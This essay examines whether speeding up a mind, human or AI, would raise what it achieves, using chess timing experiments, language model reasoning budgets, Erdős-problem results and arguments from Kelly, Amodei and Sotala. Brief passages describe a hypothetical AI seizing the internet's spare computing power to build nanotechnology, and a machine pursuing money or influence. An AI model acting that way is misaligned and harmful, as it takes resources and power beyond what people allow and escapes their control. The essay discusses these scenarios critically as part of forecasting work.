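If a problem would take a mind 50 years at its original speed and the answer is due in one, the mind can solve it in time with a speedup s of 50 or more. If the mind would never solve the problem at its original speed, the time needed, T, is infinite and no speedup is enough. Speed therefore greatly expands what a mind can solve by a given date, but not what it could solve in unlimited time.

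The value of an answer can depend on when it arrives, as with weather forecasts. A program that takes a week to calculate tomorrow's weather is useless, even if its answer is perfect. Run 300 times faster, the same program finishes in 34 minutes and becomes very valuable, although it performs the same calculation.

Vinge and Walsh are right that speed doesn't help with problems a mind could never solve, however long it had, and chess may well be such a problem for a dog. Speed does help with tasks that have deadlines, such as Yampolskiy's timed tests and live speech recognition. Chalmers measures intelligence at equal speed, so he can say that a faster mind is no more intelligent and still agree that it would get more done in the same time.

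In practice the two kinds of problem are hard to tell apart. If a problem would take someone 10,000 years, we would normally say they can't solve it. At s = 10,000 they would solve it in a year, and other people would probably call the solution a stroke of genius. Nobody can tell from an answer alone whether it came from a better mind or from an ordinary mind that had a very long time. Nobody knows T in advance for an open problem either, and it might be 20 years, 20,000 years or infinite.

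A fast mind may also wear out. Vinge thought one of his fast prisoners would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a millionfold speedup, three weeks is about 57,000 subjective years, far longer than the few subjective centuries Hanson gives an emulation. If L is the longest subjective time for which a mind stays useful, it can solve a problem only if T exceeds neither s × D nor L. If L is 200 years and the deadline is one year, a single mind gains nothing from a speedup above 200.

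### How little brute search gains

For some problems, T is finite but so large that even an enormous speedup makes little difference. The simplest way to solve a problem is to try every combination of choices. If each choice has two options, adding one more choice doubles the number of combinations, so ten choices give 1,024 combinations and twenty give more than a million.

A mind that can check s times as many combinations in the same time can therefore handle only a few more choices:

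additional choices = log(s) ÷ log(number of options per choice).

With a speedup of s = 300 and two options per choice, the gain is log₂(300), or about 8.2 choices. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so the same speedup lets a player who checks every possibility look only about 1.6 moves further ahead, counting each player's moves separately.

| Options per choice | s = 300 | s = 10,000 | s = 1,000,000 |
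|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.2 | 13.3 | 19.9 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 8.4 | 12.6 |
| 35 (chess) | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 250 (Go) | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

Good judgement helps far more than speed here. If a strong chess player sees at a glance that only three of the 35 moves deserve attention, looking eight moves ahead means checking 6,561 sequences instead of about 2.25 trillion. That reduces the work by a factor of more than 300 million, so it saves far more time than a millionfold speedup would. A player who chose moves at random would still lose to a child with some idea of what mattered on the board, even if the player chose them a million times faster.

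Walsh uses a related argument from computational complexity, the study of how quickly the work needed to solve problems grows as they get larger. For some problems it grows so fast that even exponentially better computers soon fall behind. Other problems are undecidable, which means no program can solve every case, however fast it runs. One example is determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Yampolskiy accepts this but replies that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty, so a machine could be vastly superhuman without solving the impossible ones.

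Walsh also concedes that many of these results are about the worst case, while AI systems usually rely on rules of thumb. *Complexity no Bar to AI* shows how large the difference can be with the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Somebody who could just manage to check every route through 20 cities could, at s = 300, check every route through 21 but not 22, because the 21st city multiplies the number of routes by 20 and the 22nd by another 21. Yet mathematicians have found the shortest route through 85,900 places, and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest.

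These successes depended on much better methods as well as fast computers. This supports the critics, since speed alone would have achieved almost nothing. But people found the methods by thinking, and a faster mathematician would have found them sooner. The table of extra choices describes a mind that spends all its additional time on the same crude search. A human mind that got stuck could look for a better approach, and researchers in many fields spend most of their time doing this.

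Speed helps more with easier classes of problem, even without a new method. If doubling the size of a problem quadruples the work, a 300-fold speedup allows problems about 17 times larger. If the work is proportional to the size, as in proofreading a text, the same speedup allows texts 300 times as long.

### Linear gains from exponential growth

The history of computing offers a rough test of how much additional computing power improves results. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) cites Neil Thompson and colleagues' survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at most linearly. Each doubling of computing power thus brought no more improvement than the last, although it added twice as much computing power.

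Thorstad, a philosopher, also considers the number of transistors on the best chips, which rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. He finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He argues that anyone who thinks so must explain what "intelligent" means here and why such an increase would bring the powers people expect of a superintelligence.

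His evidence is only an indirect guide to the effect of speeding up a person, because it concerns total computing power, much of it parallel, and computers that were not running a human-like mind. But it gives a sense of scale. The 33-million-fold increase over 50 years amounts to 25 doublings, and a 300-fold speedup is a little over eight. If thinking time followed the same pattern, s = 300 would be worth about as much as 16 years of this growth in hardware, which would be a substantial improvement but not a godlike one.

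How impressive linear growth is depends on the scale used to measure it. Walsh makes this point against his opponents, noting that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if we measure intelligence on a logarithmic scale. Thorstad's chess example shows the reverse. Chess players measure their strength in Elo points, and every 400 points between two players multiply the stronger player's odds of winning by ten. A steady gain in Elo points is therefore an exponential gain in those odds.

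If each doubling of speed adds 50 rating points, a plausible figure for a chess program, a 300-fold speedup adds about 410. Against an opponent that was previously its equal, the program would then score 91 per cent instead of 50 per cent, though it would search only a few moves further ahead than before.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* makes a similar calculation with real chess ratings. In 2016 the best program, Komodo, was rated 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, had peaked at 2882. With a 476-point lead, Komodo would score about 94 per cent against him. If no games were drawn, it would win a five-game match 99.8 per cent of the time. Top players often draw, so the true figure would be different, but a moderate advantage in each game does become an overwhelming one over a match, as the essay says. The same can happen in business. Shipping companies' profit margins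 are so low that one with routes 1 or 2 per cent more efficient than its rivals' would have a major advantage.

This is a good reply to the claim that fast minds would not matter because of diminishing returns, but it applies mainly to competition, where performing slightly better can win the whole prize. A weather forecaster isn't competing with the weather. If a large increase in computing power extends useful forecasts by one day, the benefit is one more day of warning, whatever scale we use to measure it.

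The essay also says that small advantages accumulate outside competitions. If a project has 100 steps that must all succeed, a person who makes a fatal mistake on 1 per cent of steps will complete it 37 per cent of the time. A faster mind could use its extra time to check every step. If this reduced fatal mistakes to one in a thousand steps, the project would succeed 90 per cent of the time. Repeated checking makes careless mistakes rarer, but it probably won't remove a false assumption that seems obviously true to the mind, because checking removes only mistakes that the mind can recognise.

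## Evidence from people and AI systems on speed and ability

Nobody can run a human brain 300 times faster, so the evidence on whether speed improves thinking is indirect. Psychologists have studied the small differences in speed between people, and programmers have given machines hundreds of times as many steps to work on a problem. Extra steps usually improve a machine's results, but the gains tend to shrink as more are added, and a better program can help more than a great deal of extra time.

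### Quick reactions and test scores

Psychologists measure mental speed with tasks that anyone could solve given enough time, according to *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests*. In the Hick task, for example, one of several lights comes on and the participant presses the matching button as quickly as possible. People who are quick at such tasks also tend to do well on intelligence tests. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023) cites an analysis of 172 studies with 53,542 participants that found this link for many measures of reaction time.

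*How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* reports a correlation of −0.42 between reaction times in the Hick task and scores on a reasoning test, meaning that people with shorter times tended to score higher. If the same correlation held for IQ, people one standard deviation faster than average would score about 6 points above average. The test's time limit might explain some of this, since quick people reach more questions. But when the researchers statistically separated out that effect, the correlation was still −0.32, which would mean an advantage of about 5 points.

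The link therefore isn't just a product of timed tests, but it doesn't show that speed causes better reasoning. Some psychologists think it does, perhaps because a fast mind can use information before forgetting it. Others think the main cause of good reasoning is working memory, the ability to keep several things in mind at once. Schirner and colleagues note that people who train on speed tasks don't improve at tasks they haven't practised, which is important evidence against the causal view. However, the training may only teach people to do a particular task efficiently, without making their brains faster.

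### Speeding people up with nicotine

A better test is to make the same people faster and see whether they reason better. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018), in *Faster, but not smarter*, did this with nicotine patches. The 47 participants took the tests once with nicotine and once with a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. In the speed task, participants memorised a short list and judged whether an item shown afterwards had been on it.

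Nicotine shortened the participants' reaction times. It also made the P3, a brain wave that appears about a third of a second or more after a stimulus, arrive earlier, so the participants were not just moving their fingers faster. But the researchers found no significant effect on intelligence test scores. They concluded that speed doesn't cause intelligence, and that some structural feature of the brain may produce both.

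This conclusion is stronger than the numbers justify. *Faster equals smarter*, a conference abstract on the experiment, estimated that nicotine explained about 8 per cent of the variation in reaction times, 12 per cent in P3 timing and 5 per cent in intelligence test scores. The estimate for test scores was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.078), but it is not much smaller than the one for reaction times. A sample of 47 people is too small to rule out a modest effect on reasoning.

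An older experiment had the opposite result. In *Smoking and Raven IQ*, participants scored significantly higher on a difficult reasoning test when they smoked than when they did not. The experiment had only sixteen participants, and the result was significant only by a one-sided test, which can detect improvement but not decline. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.08, almost the same as in the later experiment. The participants also knew when they were smoking, which could have affected their performance.

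Nicotine affects more than speed. *Nicotine and Cognition in Cognitively Normal Older Adults* describes an experiment in which a nicotine spray helped the weakest performers but made the strongest ones worse, perhaps by overstimulating them. Science Norway's *Nicotine worsens processing ability* reports on a Copenhagen experiment in which 24 non-smokers answered faster but less well on nicotine. If the drug speeds up thinking but also makes people careless, the carelessness could hide any benefit of the speed.

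The small size of the speedup is a bigger problem for applying these results to machines. If nicotine made a person 5 per cent faster, a 45-minute test would feel a little over two minutes longer. A 300-fold speedup would take 117 such increases, compounded. The experiments are evidence against the idea that clever people are clever mainly because their brains run a little faster, but they can't show what somebody would do with five subjective hours for every minute of clock time.

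### High scorers take longer over hard problems

Schirner and colleagues analysed test results from 1,176 young adults. One of the tests measured reasoning, with no time limit, using 24 increasingly hard questions that each showed a pattern with a missing piece. High scorers were faster on simple speed tasks, as in earlier studies, but they took longer than lower scorers to answer reasoning questions correctly. On the reasoning test, the correlation between the number of correct answers and the typical time for a correct answer was 0.72.

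This is partly because the test ends after five wrong answers in a row, so only good reasoners reach the hardest questions, which take everyone longer. The researchers therefore compared people's times on each question separately. High scorers gave correct answers faster on the first eight questions and more slowly on the other sixteen.

Lucky guesses may explain part of the remaining difference. Each question has five answer options, so someone who gives up and guesses is right a fifth of the time. Such guesses are quick, and on hard questions they probably make up a larger share of low scorers' correct answers.

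Schirner and colleagues propose an explanation based on computer models of 650 participants' brains. Each model linked 379 brain regions and fed their activity into a small circuit that chose between two options. When the regions' activity was more synchronised, the circuit gathered evidence for longer before choosing and made fewer mistakes. Models of people with higher reasoning scores also tended to be slower and more accurate, though only for some choices of brain regions. The models made only these simple choices and did not solve the test questions, so they suggest a possible mechanism but don't establish it.

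These results concern how long people think before they answer, not how fast each step of thought is, so they don't count against the speed argument. If someone normally gives up after 30 seconds, at s = 2 they would give up after 15 seconds with the same answer. They would do better only if they used the saved time to keep thinking. The high scorers' behaviour suggests that taking more steps over a hard problem is worthwhile, and a fast mind could take those steps without missing a deadline.

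### Extra time as a substitute for speed

A program running for eight minutes can do the same steps, and reach the same answer, as one running eight times faster for one minute. Researchers can therefore test the effect of a speedup on a program by giving it more time. This works for very large speedups, and unlike a person, the program doesn't get tired or bored.

A program can use extra steps to follow one line of thought further or to make many separate attempts. Separate attempts don't need a faster machine, because a hundred computers can make a hundred attempts at once. Improvement from more attempts is therefore evidence for the value of computing power in general, while improvement from longer chains of thought is evidence for the value of speed.

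### Chess programs with more time

Chess gives the clearest measurements. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics* describes a 2016 experiment in which Andreas Strangmüller had the program Komodo 9.3 play against itself, giving one side twice as much time as the other. He ran 3,000 games at each of eight time limits. In the shortest games, the side with less time had 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move.

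| Time for the slower side (seconds per game) | Gain from the doubling (Elo points) | Won | Drew | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 144 | 45% | 49% | 6% |
| 40 | 133 | 41% | 54% | 5% |
| 80 | 112 | 37% | 58% | 5% |
| 160 | 101 | 33% | 63% | 4% |
| 320 | 93 | 30% | 65% | 4% |
| 640 | 73 | 25% | 70% | 4% |
| 1,280 | 59 | 22% | 73% | 5% |
| 2,560 | 51 | 19% | 77% | 4% |

Eight doublings multiply the time by 256, close to the factor of 300 used earlier for a fast human. The gains add up to 766 Elo points, enough in theory to score about 99 per cent against the original opponent. The earlier estimate of 410 points for a 300-fold speedup was based on 50 points per doubling, which fits only the longest of these games.

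Draws explain part of the decline. Two very strong players make few losing mistakes, so most of their games are drawn and even a much better player can't win many of them. Excluding draws, the side with more time won 89 per cent of games in the shortest match and 81 per cent in the longest. Extra time still helped in the longest match, but the program had fewer chances to benefit from it. The gains might shrink more slowly in a field with harder problems.

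In tests of the leading chess program, Stockfish, eight times as much time was worth 218 Elo points in games of about a minute per side, according to *Useful data*, a collection of the program's test results. Running it on eight processors at once for the normal time was worth 179 points. Chess programs can therefore divide their search well among processors, but one processor eight times as fast is still better than eight ordinary ones.

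The same collection shows that longer thinking needs more memory. Stockfish stores positions it has already examined so that it doesn't have to examine them again. Cutting this store from 64 megabytes to one weakened it by 48 points in games of a minute per side, and by 94 points in games four times as long. A speedup without more memory would therefore be less useful, and the same may be true of speeding up a human mind with an ordinary working memory.

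Better software can make up for a lot less thinking time. Stockfish 17 came out in 2024, three years after Stockfish 14. To play equally well, the older version needs about six times as long in ten-second games and about sixteen times as long in one-minute games. This time disadvantage grows in longer games even though the gap in Elo points may shrink. Computer Chess Index (2026) puts Stockfish 18 ahead of Stockfish 10 by 424 points in short games and 272 in very long ones. At long time limits, each doubling of thinking time adds so little strength that the weaker program needs many doublings to close even a small gap.

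Stockfish 10 also has to examine about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to look 49 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. By this measure, six years of better programming helped more than a 300-fold speedup would have. The comparison exaggerates the improvement somewhat, because the newer program skips more lines of play and may occasionally skip an important one.

### Language models that think for longer

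Language models also do better with more test-time compute, the computation a trained model spends on one problem. On the Artificial Analysis intelligence index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest reasoning setting and as much as 58 at its highest, but the highest setting takes 59 times as long on the timing test. That is almost six doublings of time, so each doubling adds about four points on average. Two settings aren't enough to show where the gains level off.

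For difficult mathematics, the gain can be larger. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports January 2026 results on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems. GPT-5.2 solved 17 per cent at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-5.2 Pro, which uses more computation, solved 31 per cent, including four problems that no model had solved before. OpenAI hasn't explained exactly how the versions differ, and Epoch tested the Pro version by hand through the ChatGPT website, so computation may not account for the whole gain.

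A weaker model can sometimes match a stronger one by thinking longer. Claude Haiku 5.5 at its highest setting roughly matches Opus 5.5 at its lowest, but Haiku would have to run 30 times faster to finish the timing test in the same time as Opus. Opus could also still improve by thinking longer.

### Does training add abilities or only save attempts?

Companies improve their models' reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model tries many problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model, the model before this training, could not solve even with more attempts.

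They used a measure called pass@k. The model makes k attempts at each problem, and a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem each time, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 72 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues compared base and trained models with 7 billion to 32 billion weights on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

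A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a 3 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems. Training raises the chance to 90 per cent for 60 of them and lowers it to zero for the other 40. With one attempt at each problem, the base model solves about three and the trained model about 54. With 128 attempts at each, the base model solves about 98 and the trained model only 60.

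Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models had guessed the right answers. They examined 25 school mathematics problems that a base model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts. For 24 of them, at least one attempt reached the answer by correct reasoning. The base models could also already have produced the reasoning that the trained models used. The researchers conclude that current training makes a model produce its good ideas more often but doesn't give it new ones.

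*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model if the training follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. The two positions are compatible if the models in the 2025 experiments received the wrong kind of training or too little of it. Those models were also small by 2026 standards, so the results may not apply to leading models.

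The distinction between a new ability and a more efficient search is also unclear. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would eventually write any proof. Yue and colleagues recognise this and use numbers of attempts that are feasible in practice. If training raises the chance of success from one in a billion to one in ten, it makes no practical difference whether we call the result a new ability or a more efficient search.

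Their results support both sides of the speed argument. A base model that runs 128 times faster could beat its trained version on some problems, which suggests that speed can replace some training. But this works only if something can identify the correct attempt among the 128. Programming tests and proof-checking software can do this. In business or politics, a fast thinker with 128 plans might not know which one was good. Since the attempts are separate, 128 copies at ordinary speed would also do as well as one fast copy.

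### Sixty-eight open problems

In September 2026 Epoch published a test of how far extra thinking takes leading models on unsolved problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular. Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest from the 652 problems still open there. He also required that a solution by a person would deserve a paper in a leading journal.

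Each model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It worked alone, using mathematical software and an offline library of papers. It got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

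An accident provided some evidence about larger budgets. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch calculated its costs using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost between $545 and $572. Almost doubling the budget raised the number of conjectures Astra solved from two to three, though Epoch left the third, which cost $405, out of the score.

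Epoch then made more attempts with Astra, many of them with larger budgets.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which no two groups have the same sum. Erdős believed there was a limit to how tightly such numbers could be packed, but Astra disproved this.

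The table shows how much speed can matter when there is a deadline. Astra's six solutions to problem 74 took 5, 6, 8, 12, 15 and 19 hours, so only three would have met a ten-hour deadline. If the model and its tools had run twice as fast, all six would have met it. The same speedup would have brought all four attempts at problem 126 under ten hours, where two took less than ten hours and the others took 16 and 17.

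But speed alone might have achieved nothing on most of the other conjectures. Epoch made 172 complete attempts at 56 of them, and every one failed. The scored run cost about $20,000 and produced two solutions, while all the attempts together cost more than $220,000 and produced five. Adamczewski and Bloom interpret the results more optimistically, as a sign that spending more finds more solutions, and they call for systematic tests. The extra money did find more solutions, but at a much higher average cost.

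The failures don't prove that the remaining problems are beyond Astra. If each attempt at the 56 conjectures had the same chance of success, 172 failures in a row would make a chance above about 1.7 per cent unlikely. The chance could be zero, in which case neither more speed nor more copies would help, but it could also be 1 per cent, which would mean one solution per hundred attempts on average. A hundred attempts of 72 hours each would take 300 days one after another, one day at 300 times the speed, or three days if a hundred copies worked in parallel at normal speed.

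Part of the difficulty comes from Lean rather than the mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model's earlier solution to another Erdős problem. The ordinary proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version had 1.2 million lines because it had to prove a deep result that mathematicians can simply cite. A model could therefore find the right idea but run out of money before finishing the Lean proof.

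Comparing the models suggests that a stronger model helped much more than extra thinking. Astra's cheapest solution to problem 74 cost $47, and the same number of tokens would have cost about $25 at Sol's prices. Sol failed on the same problem after using $300 worth of tokens, roughly twelve times as many. Sol had only one attempt, and Astra's cheapest solution may have come from a different setup, so twelve is not a precise estimate of Astra's advantage.

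OpenAI has reported much lower costs for other problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the company put the tokens for all ten solutions at about $2,000, or $200 each. Epoch's scored run implies about $10,000 per solution. Epoch's figure is probably higher mainly because it counts failures and the run required Lean proofs within the budget, while OpenAI's figure covers finding solutions to problems the model solved.

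### How quickly the limits move

These limits on what extra thinking can achieve did not last long. In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported that AI attempts at Erdős problems succeeded only 1 or 2 per cent of the time, mostly on easier problems. By September, Astra solved 3 per cent of a much harder selection with one attempt at each problem. By the end of October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. The list includes solutions by anyone, with any amount of computation, so it doesn't show how much of the progress came from better models.

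The hardest tier of FrontierMath gives a better comparison, because Epoch tests models on it at their maximum reasoning setting. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent in early 2026, while Claude Fable 5 reached 88 per cent later that year. Epoch corrected errors in the problems between the two results, but this can hardly explain so large a difference. Even if Opus 4.5's score had stopped improving with extra time, that limit would not have applied to AI systems a few months later.

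The limit also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives GPT-6 Astra a record score of 170 for mathematics but only 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Extra time might therefore take Astra further than Fable in mathematics but less far in software engineering.

The evidence so far suggests that running a given system faster helps a lot at first, then less and less, until switching to a better system becomes the more efficient way to improve. In chess, the gains shrink gradually and are still positive after eight doublings. The limit is sharper on open mathematical problems, where Astra solves some every time but there are many it has never solved.

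A fast human mind might not reach its limit so soon, because it would learn as it worked. Strangmüller switched off Komodo's learning for his experiment, and a language model's weights stay the same while it works on a problem. The model can make notes, but it doesn't gain experience the way a mathematician does over eight years of work on one proof. The chess and language model results may therefore underestimate how much a speedup would help a person.

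How much such learning would add depends on where new ideas come from. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, models that learned from their own attempts became more reliable but not more capable. They gained new ways of reasoning when they learned from a stronger model's answers, but a person sped up alone would have no stronger teacher. But programs that learned the board game Go by playing against themselves have discovered strategies that no person taught them. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can find out whether a new idea works just by playing.

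## Waiting for experiments, people and machines

A Go program can test an idea by playing a quick game, but a biologist has to wait for cells to grow and a company has to wait for its customers to reply. Faster thinking doesn't make the cells grow or the customers reply sooner. Under premise 5, faster thinking produces results in the world. How far it does so therefore depends on how much of a project is thinking, and on whether a fast thinker can find ways to wait less.

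### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same reasoning applies to any job in which only one part gets faster. Suppose thinking takes up a share p of a project's time, and the rest goes on experiments, deliveries and other people's decisions. If the thinking runs s times faster, it takes p/s of the original time, while the remaining 1 − p stays the same. The whole project speeds up by a factor of

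overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).

For example, a one-year project might be 90 per cent thinking. At s = 300, the thinking shrinks from almost eleven months to about 26 hours, but the other work still takes five weeks, so the whole project runs 9.7 times faster.

| Share of time spent thinking (p) | s = 300 | s = 10,000 | s = 1,000,000 | Infinite speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
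| 0.9 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 75 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 231 | 909 | 999 | 1,000 |

Unless a project consists almost entirely of thinking, it takes about as long with a thinker 300 times faster than a person as with one a million times faster. Much of the dispute about transistors and neurons therefore makes little difference to premise 5.

The formula assumes that thinking and waiting never overlap. If a researcher already plans the next experiment while the current one runs, faster planning saves even less time. The formula also assumes that thinking faster doesn't change the waiting time, an assumption that defenders of the speed argument reject.

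### Kelly against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in late 2008 that waiting would hold back even a superhuman machine. In *Thinkism*, a post on his blog, The Technium, he criticizes a scenario in which an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and works out how to design artificial proteins a few hours later. It then orders the proteins by email and uses them two days later to start building advanced nanotechnology. Kelly expects little to happen the day after such an AI appears. He calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism".

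Kelly's main example is ageing. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing research, because the necessary data don't exist yet, and experiments on living things take days, months or years to produce data. Similarly, he says, physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He accepts that computers can simulate a cell faster than it lives, but says somebody still has to check the simulation against real cells, which live at their normal speed.

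This is a strong argument against instant results, but it doesn't justify Kelly's telling readers that they can relax. He expects AI to speed up science, perhaps significantly. Even a tenfold speedup would bring a century of discoveries in ten years.

Protein folding, one of the problems in the scenario, has since become a test of Kelly's view. DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shapes of many proteins in minutes or hours, where laboratory work could take years. But it learned to do this from well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over about half a century. Kelly was right that the data had to come first, yet computation could then replace many experiments.

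### The reply to Kelly

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, begins with inventions that people could have made much earlier. The ancient Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but nobody is known to have flown in one until 1783. Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, an astronomical calculator with about 30 bronze gears, around 100 BC, and over 1,400 years passed before anyone made gearwork as complex. The essay also claims that 2,550 years separated inoculation in India from Jenner's vaccine of 1796. That figure depends on dating an eighth-century text to 750 BC. If the text is from the eighth century AD, the gap is about a thousand years.

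These cases show that a shortage of ideas can hold up progress for centuries even when nobody is waiting for data. They don't show how often this happens, because a missed invention is easy to recognise once somebody has made it.

The essay also argues that a good thinker may need surprisingly little data. In one study, half the participants recognised a portrait of Napoleon that was only six by seven pixels, or about 168 bits. They could do so only because they had seen Napoleon's portrait before, so the example supports the narrower claim that someone who already knows a lot can learn much from a small new observation.

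*Think Twice* then lists four ways to get experimental results sooner: run experiments faster, get more from each one, run many at once and choose the most useful ones. One laboratory machine already tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. Smaller experiments can also be quicker. *Think Twice* suggests dropping a grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A fall from the 56-metre tower takes about 3.4 seconds and a fall of one millimetre takes 14 thousandths of a second, so the small experiment is about 240 times faster.

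The essay's historical example of faster research is the Second World War, when it roughly estimates that innovation ran perhaps three or four times faster than before. Engineers had demonstrated radar by 1935 and a jet aircraft flew just before the war began, although the essay counts both, along with nuclear weapons, as inventions of those six years. The wartime gains also came from more money, more scientists and harder work. They show that research can speed up while physical processes run at their usual speed, but not that faster thinking would have the same effect.

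The essay concedes that real experiments must confirm any simulation, but disagrees with Kelly about how many are needed. It suggests that a higher intelligence might need ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand, though it offers no evidence for that ratio.

### What limits the value of intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between these two in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. To estimate what they could achieve, he borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and in the same way, extra intelligence is worth little when something else is scarce. He lists five things that could be:

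- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, machinery and people respond at their own pace, and experiments often have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, however clever they are.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments change slowly, and an AI that respected people would not simply override them.
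- **Physical laws.** No amount of intelligence can get around the speed of light or Landauer's limit.

Faster thinking does not by itself supply missing data or make a chaotic system predictable. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, a forecaster who wants to see ten days further ahead needs starting measurements that are 32 times more accurate. More thought about the old measurements cannot replace them.

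Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen with time. An AI might invent a way to run experiments in a test tube that now require live animals, or help to design a better system of clinical trials. He predicts that biology and medicine will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He reasons that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology, and that these depend more on ingenuity than on waiting. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

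He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although both are at least a hundredfold speedup. His reason is that he thinks a line of research needs some minimum number of experiments in sequence. If a discovery takes four successive rounds of experiments, each lasting six months, nobody can make it in one year, however many other experiments they run in parallel. In ten years, researchers could complete five such sequences in a row and pursue thousands of others alongside them.

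If everything else stayed the same, Amdahl's law implies that minds thinking 100 times faster would produce the tenfold gain Amodei predicts only if thinking takes up about 91 per cent of the time in biology today. That share seems too high, since he says himself that animal experiments take months and human ones often take years. His forecast therefore depends on AI systems reorganising the research as well as thinking faster about it.

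### Learning without waiting

Some kinds of learning need no new experiments. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) argues that old records can provide the feedback experts need to improve. He is responding to the claim that an AI could learn only slowly because knowledge requires interaction with the world. Chess players, for example, spend more time studying published games than playing opponents. They guess the grandmaster's next move, then check it. An AI could similarly learn about people by predicting how recorded conversations continue.

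Records show how people responded to what somebody said, but not how they would have responded to something else, a limitation that chess does not have. An AI with an unusual plan for persuading a government might find no comparable case in them.

The quality of the feedback matters too. Sotala cites a list of professions in which experts do or don't perform well. Weather forecasters perform well because they repeat the same task and soon find out whether they were right. Parole officers don't, and one who thought 300 times faster would still have to wait years to find out whether a prisoner reoffended.

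Sotala expects that an AI could master mathematics and software security largely without outside contact, while physics would probably need new experiments. He adds that an AI could concentrate on the fields that are quickest to learn and might gain enough capability from those alone. This is an important reply to Kelly because his examples are mostly problems that people want to solve, and a machine seeking money or influence could instead choose the projects that require the least waiting.

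### Can a fast thinker wait less?

Suppose a project takes 20 rounds, each with a month of thinking followed by a month-long experiment, or 40 months in all. At s = 300, a month of thinking takes less than two and a half hours. If nothing else changes, the experiments still take 20 months and the project runs only twice as fast.

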